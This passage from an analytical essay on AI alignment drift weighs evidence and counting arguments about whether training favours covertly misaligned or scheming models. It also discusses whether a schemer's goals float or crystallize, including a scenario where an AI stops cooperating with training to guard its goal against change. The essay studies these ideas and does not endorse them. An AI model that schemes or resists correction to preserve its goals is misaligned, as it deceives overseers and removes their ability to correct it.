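Llama's choices hardly changed. A second model, GPT-4o mini, became more misaligned and then less so as training continued, which the hypothesis does not predict. Clymer and colleagues could not explain the difference between the models and call the results inconclusive. Even a steady rise in misalignment would have been hard to interpret, because training on examples can teach a model new tendencies directly.

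Other evidence is also mixed. Clymer and colleagues cite a study by Qi and others in which training on harmless data undid some of a model's alignment training. They also point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose written reasoning appears mostly benign although its developers did not train it to be harmless or honest. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) reports that the values behind Olmo 3's answers changed between stages of training, perhaps in ways its developers did not intend. After one stage, for example, the model was less safe. But each stage used new data or a new objective, so these changes did not happen at constant reward.

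### Is hidden misalignment more common than alignment?

Clymer and colleagues themselves raise the objection that hidden misalignment is also a very specific state. A misaligned AI remains in place only if it performs as well as an aligned one and passes the same tests. Most random changes would not produce such an AI, so the comparison with heat does not explain why an aligned AI would drift into that state in particular.

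Clymer and colleagues answer that there may be many more ways to be covertly misaligned than to be aligned. For this to cause drift, the covertly misaligned regions of weight space must be much larger in total than the aligned regions, paths of low training loss must connect the two, and long training must tend to end in larger regions wherever it starts. Clymer and colleagues know of no tests of these claims.

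If neutral paths exist, the claim about long training holds for a single lineage that mutates at random. But gradient training could stay in a small region for much longer.

The claim about size is a form of the counting argument, which Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* applies to what training produces in the first place. Many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, that is, to perform well in training in order to gain power later. The other goals that lead to good performance are much more specific. If nothing else favours them, a schemer seems the more likely outcome.

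Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, so a function that fits the examples can give any of 19,999 possible sums for each of the other 99,999,008. Almost all functions that fit the examples therefore fail on new problems, yet the network learned to add.

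Networks can learn the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope describe experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers to fit their training data but fail on new images. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data and scored below 53% on new images, where guessing scores 50%. They were often close in weight space to a network that scored 98.5% after ordinary training. The existence of a nearby alternative with equal training performance is therefore weak evidence that training will produce it.

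Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares counting arguments about AI to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare for evolution to find. Maynard Smith's condition answers the creationist argument because it concerns only the neighbours of working proteins, so it can hold even if working proteins are rare overall.

The result of a counting argument also depends on which objects one counts. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. Similarly, half of the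 64 truth tables that pass the stricter evaluation make the robot drive off in the dark, while none of the 16 passing two-gate circuits do.

Defenders of counting arguments reply that one should count weight settings instead of functions. Because weight settings are biased toward simple functions, this count is compatible with the fact that networks generalise. But nobody knows how to sort the weight settings of a large network by motive, so the count for schemers remains unknown.

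One reply to Belrose and Pope's essay argues that the bias toward simplicity could itself favour unintended goals. A program for the intended goal has to specify it, but a shorter program could leave the goal unspecified and pursue whatever happens to be stored where the goal would be. Counting and simplicity would then both favour unintended goals, because each unspecified bit can take either value.

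This reply assumes that a network stores its goal separately from the skills it uses to pursue it. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a separation, because keeping skills general enough for any goal is inefficient. They regard goals as a way of describing behaviour. For example, a frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots. If all the dots in its pond are flies, Belrose and Pope think there is no fact beyond the frog's behaviour about which of the two it is after.

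Even on that view, frogs that behave identically in the pond could respond differently to a black pellet. The dispute about motives then becomes a question about behaviour on untested inputs, which still matters if an AI encounters such inputs after training.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of the counting argument does not justify so low a figure, because a bad argument for a claim is not evidence against the claim. The figure has to rest on their other arguments. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when subtle cues suggest that it could escape.

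### Do goals float?

In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, Carlsmith describes a case that closely resembles a neutral network. Suppose an AI wants to maximize paperclips and performs well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. If training changed its goal to staples, it would perform equally well for the same reason. Once an AI behaves this way, the content of its long-term goal no longer affects its reward, so the goal seems free to "float around" among all goals that would motivate the same behaviour.

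The opposing view, which Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, is that goals stop changing at this point. On this view, the AI already aims at high reward, so training doesn't push it toward a different goal and improves only its skills. But the lack of pressure to change a goal does not by itself keep the goal fixed. In a circuit, an entry can drift because selection does not act on it.

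Under gradient training, a goal would still drift only if something moved it, such as noise or updates meant for other behaviour. Weight decay could give the drift a direction by shrinking parts of the network that training no longer uses. Mallen suggests that a schemer that only has to earn reward in training could turn into an AI that simply wants reward, since that requires less circuitry. Such a change would produce a simpler motive, but not necessarily the intended one.

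A motive that guides behaviour on many training inputs can drift much less. If a coding agent's wish to pass tests weakened, the agent would write worse programs and lose reward, and training would correct the change. Selection may have protected the Boolean network robot's table entries in the same way. A schemer's long-term goal lacks this protection if its only effect in training is to make the AI seek reward.

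That effect may not be the only one. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who stacks bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. After every brick, a machine alters the altruist's brain to strengthen whatever led to good stacking. If values, habits and skills overlap in the brain, the altruist may come to love well-stacked bricks and lose interest in giving the money away. Training would then shift the motive toward the trained task, rather than leave it fixed or let it drift at random.

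Floating could also undermine itself. An AI that wants paperclips and expects training to replace that goal with staples has little reason to cooperate. If it stops performing well, its goal affects its reward again and the plateau disappears. But an AI that wanted staples would face the same problem, so training might have no rewarded alternative to move to, and the first AI would again have a reason to cooperate. Carlsmith does not resolve this loop, but guesses that an AI that knew its goal would change in this way would not cooperate. Circuits avoid the loop because their output does not depend on expectations about future mutations.

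### What remains unanswered

Clymer and colleagues guess that their hypothesis is either wrong or harmless in practice. It would be wrong if hidden misalignment does not take up much more of weight space than alignment, or if every path to it lowers performance. It could be harmless if selection removes AI systems that drift quickly. They also see reasons for concern, because future systems may train for longer, have more memory and become better at hiding their motives.

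The circuits partly show which of these possibilities is more likely. Motives must differ in behaviour that people care about, or the dispute would have no practical importance. Mallen's three families make a large plateau plausible, although nobody has measured it. It is less clear whether the plateau is connected. Huang and colleagues changed policies substantially while preserving their reward, but they did not measure motives. A penalty for fooling detectors could also separate aligned models from covertly misaligned ones.

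We have the least evidence on whether training moves a model from one motive to another while its reward stays the same. Random mutation moves a language model's weights a long way, but the harm researchers have measured so far is lost ability. It is doubtful that gradient training even moves the weights far in flat directions.

A direct test would have to measure motives separately from rewarded behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) begins to do this by giving models beliefs about which neutral coding style, such as a loop or a more compact expression, will earn more reward. A model that seeks reward should then favour that style. The results apply only to the coding tasks tested. To look for drift, researchers could repeat such measurements on successive versions of one model after its reward has levelled off. The tasks would need to be varied enough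 to distinguish a change of motive from a change of habit.
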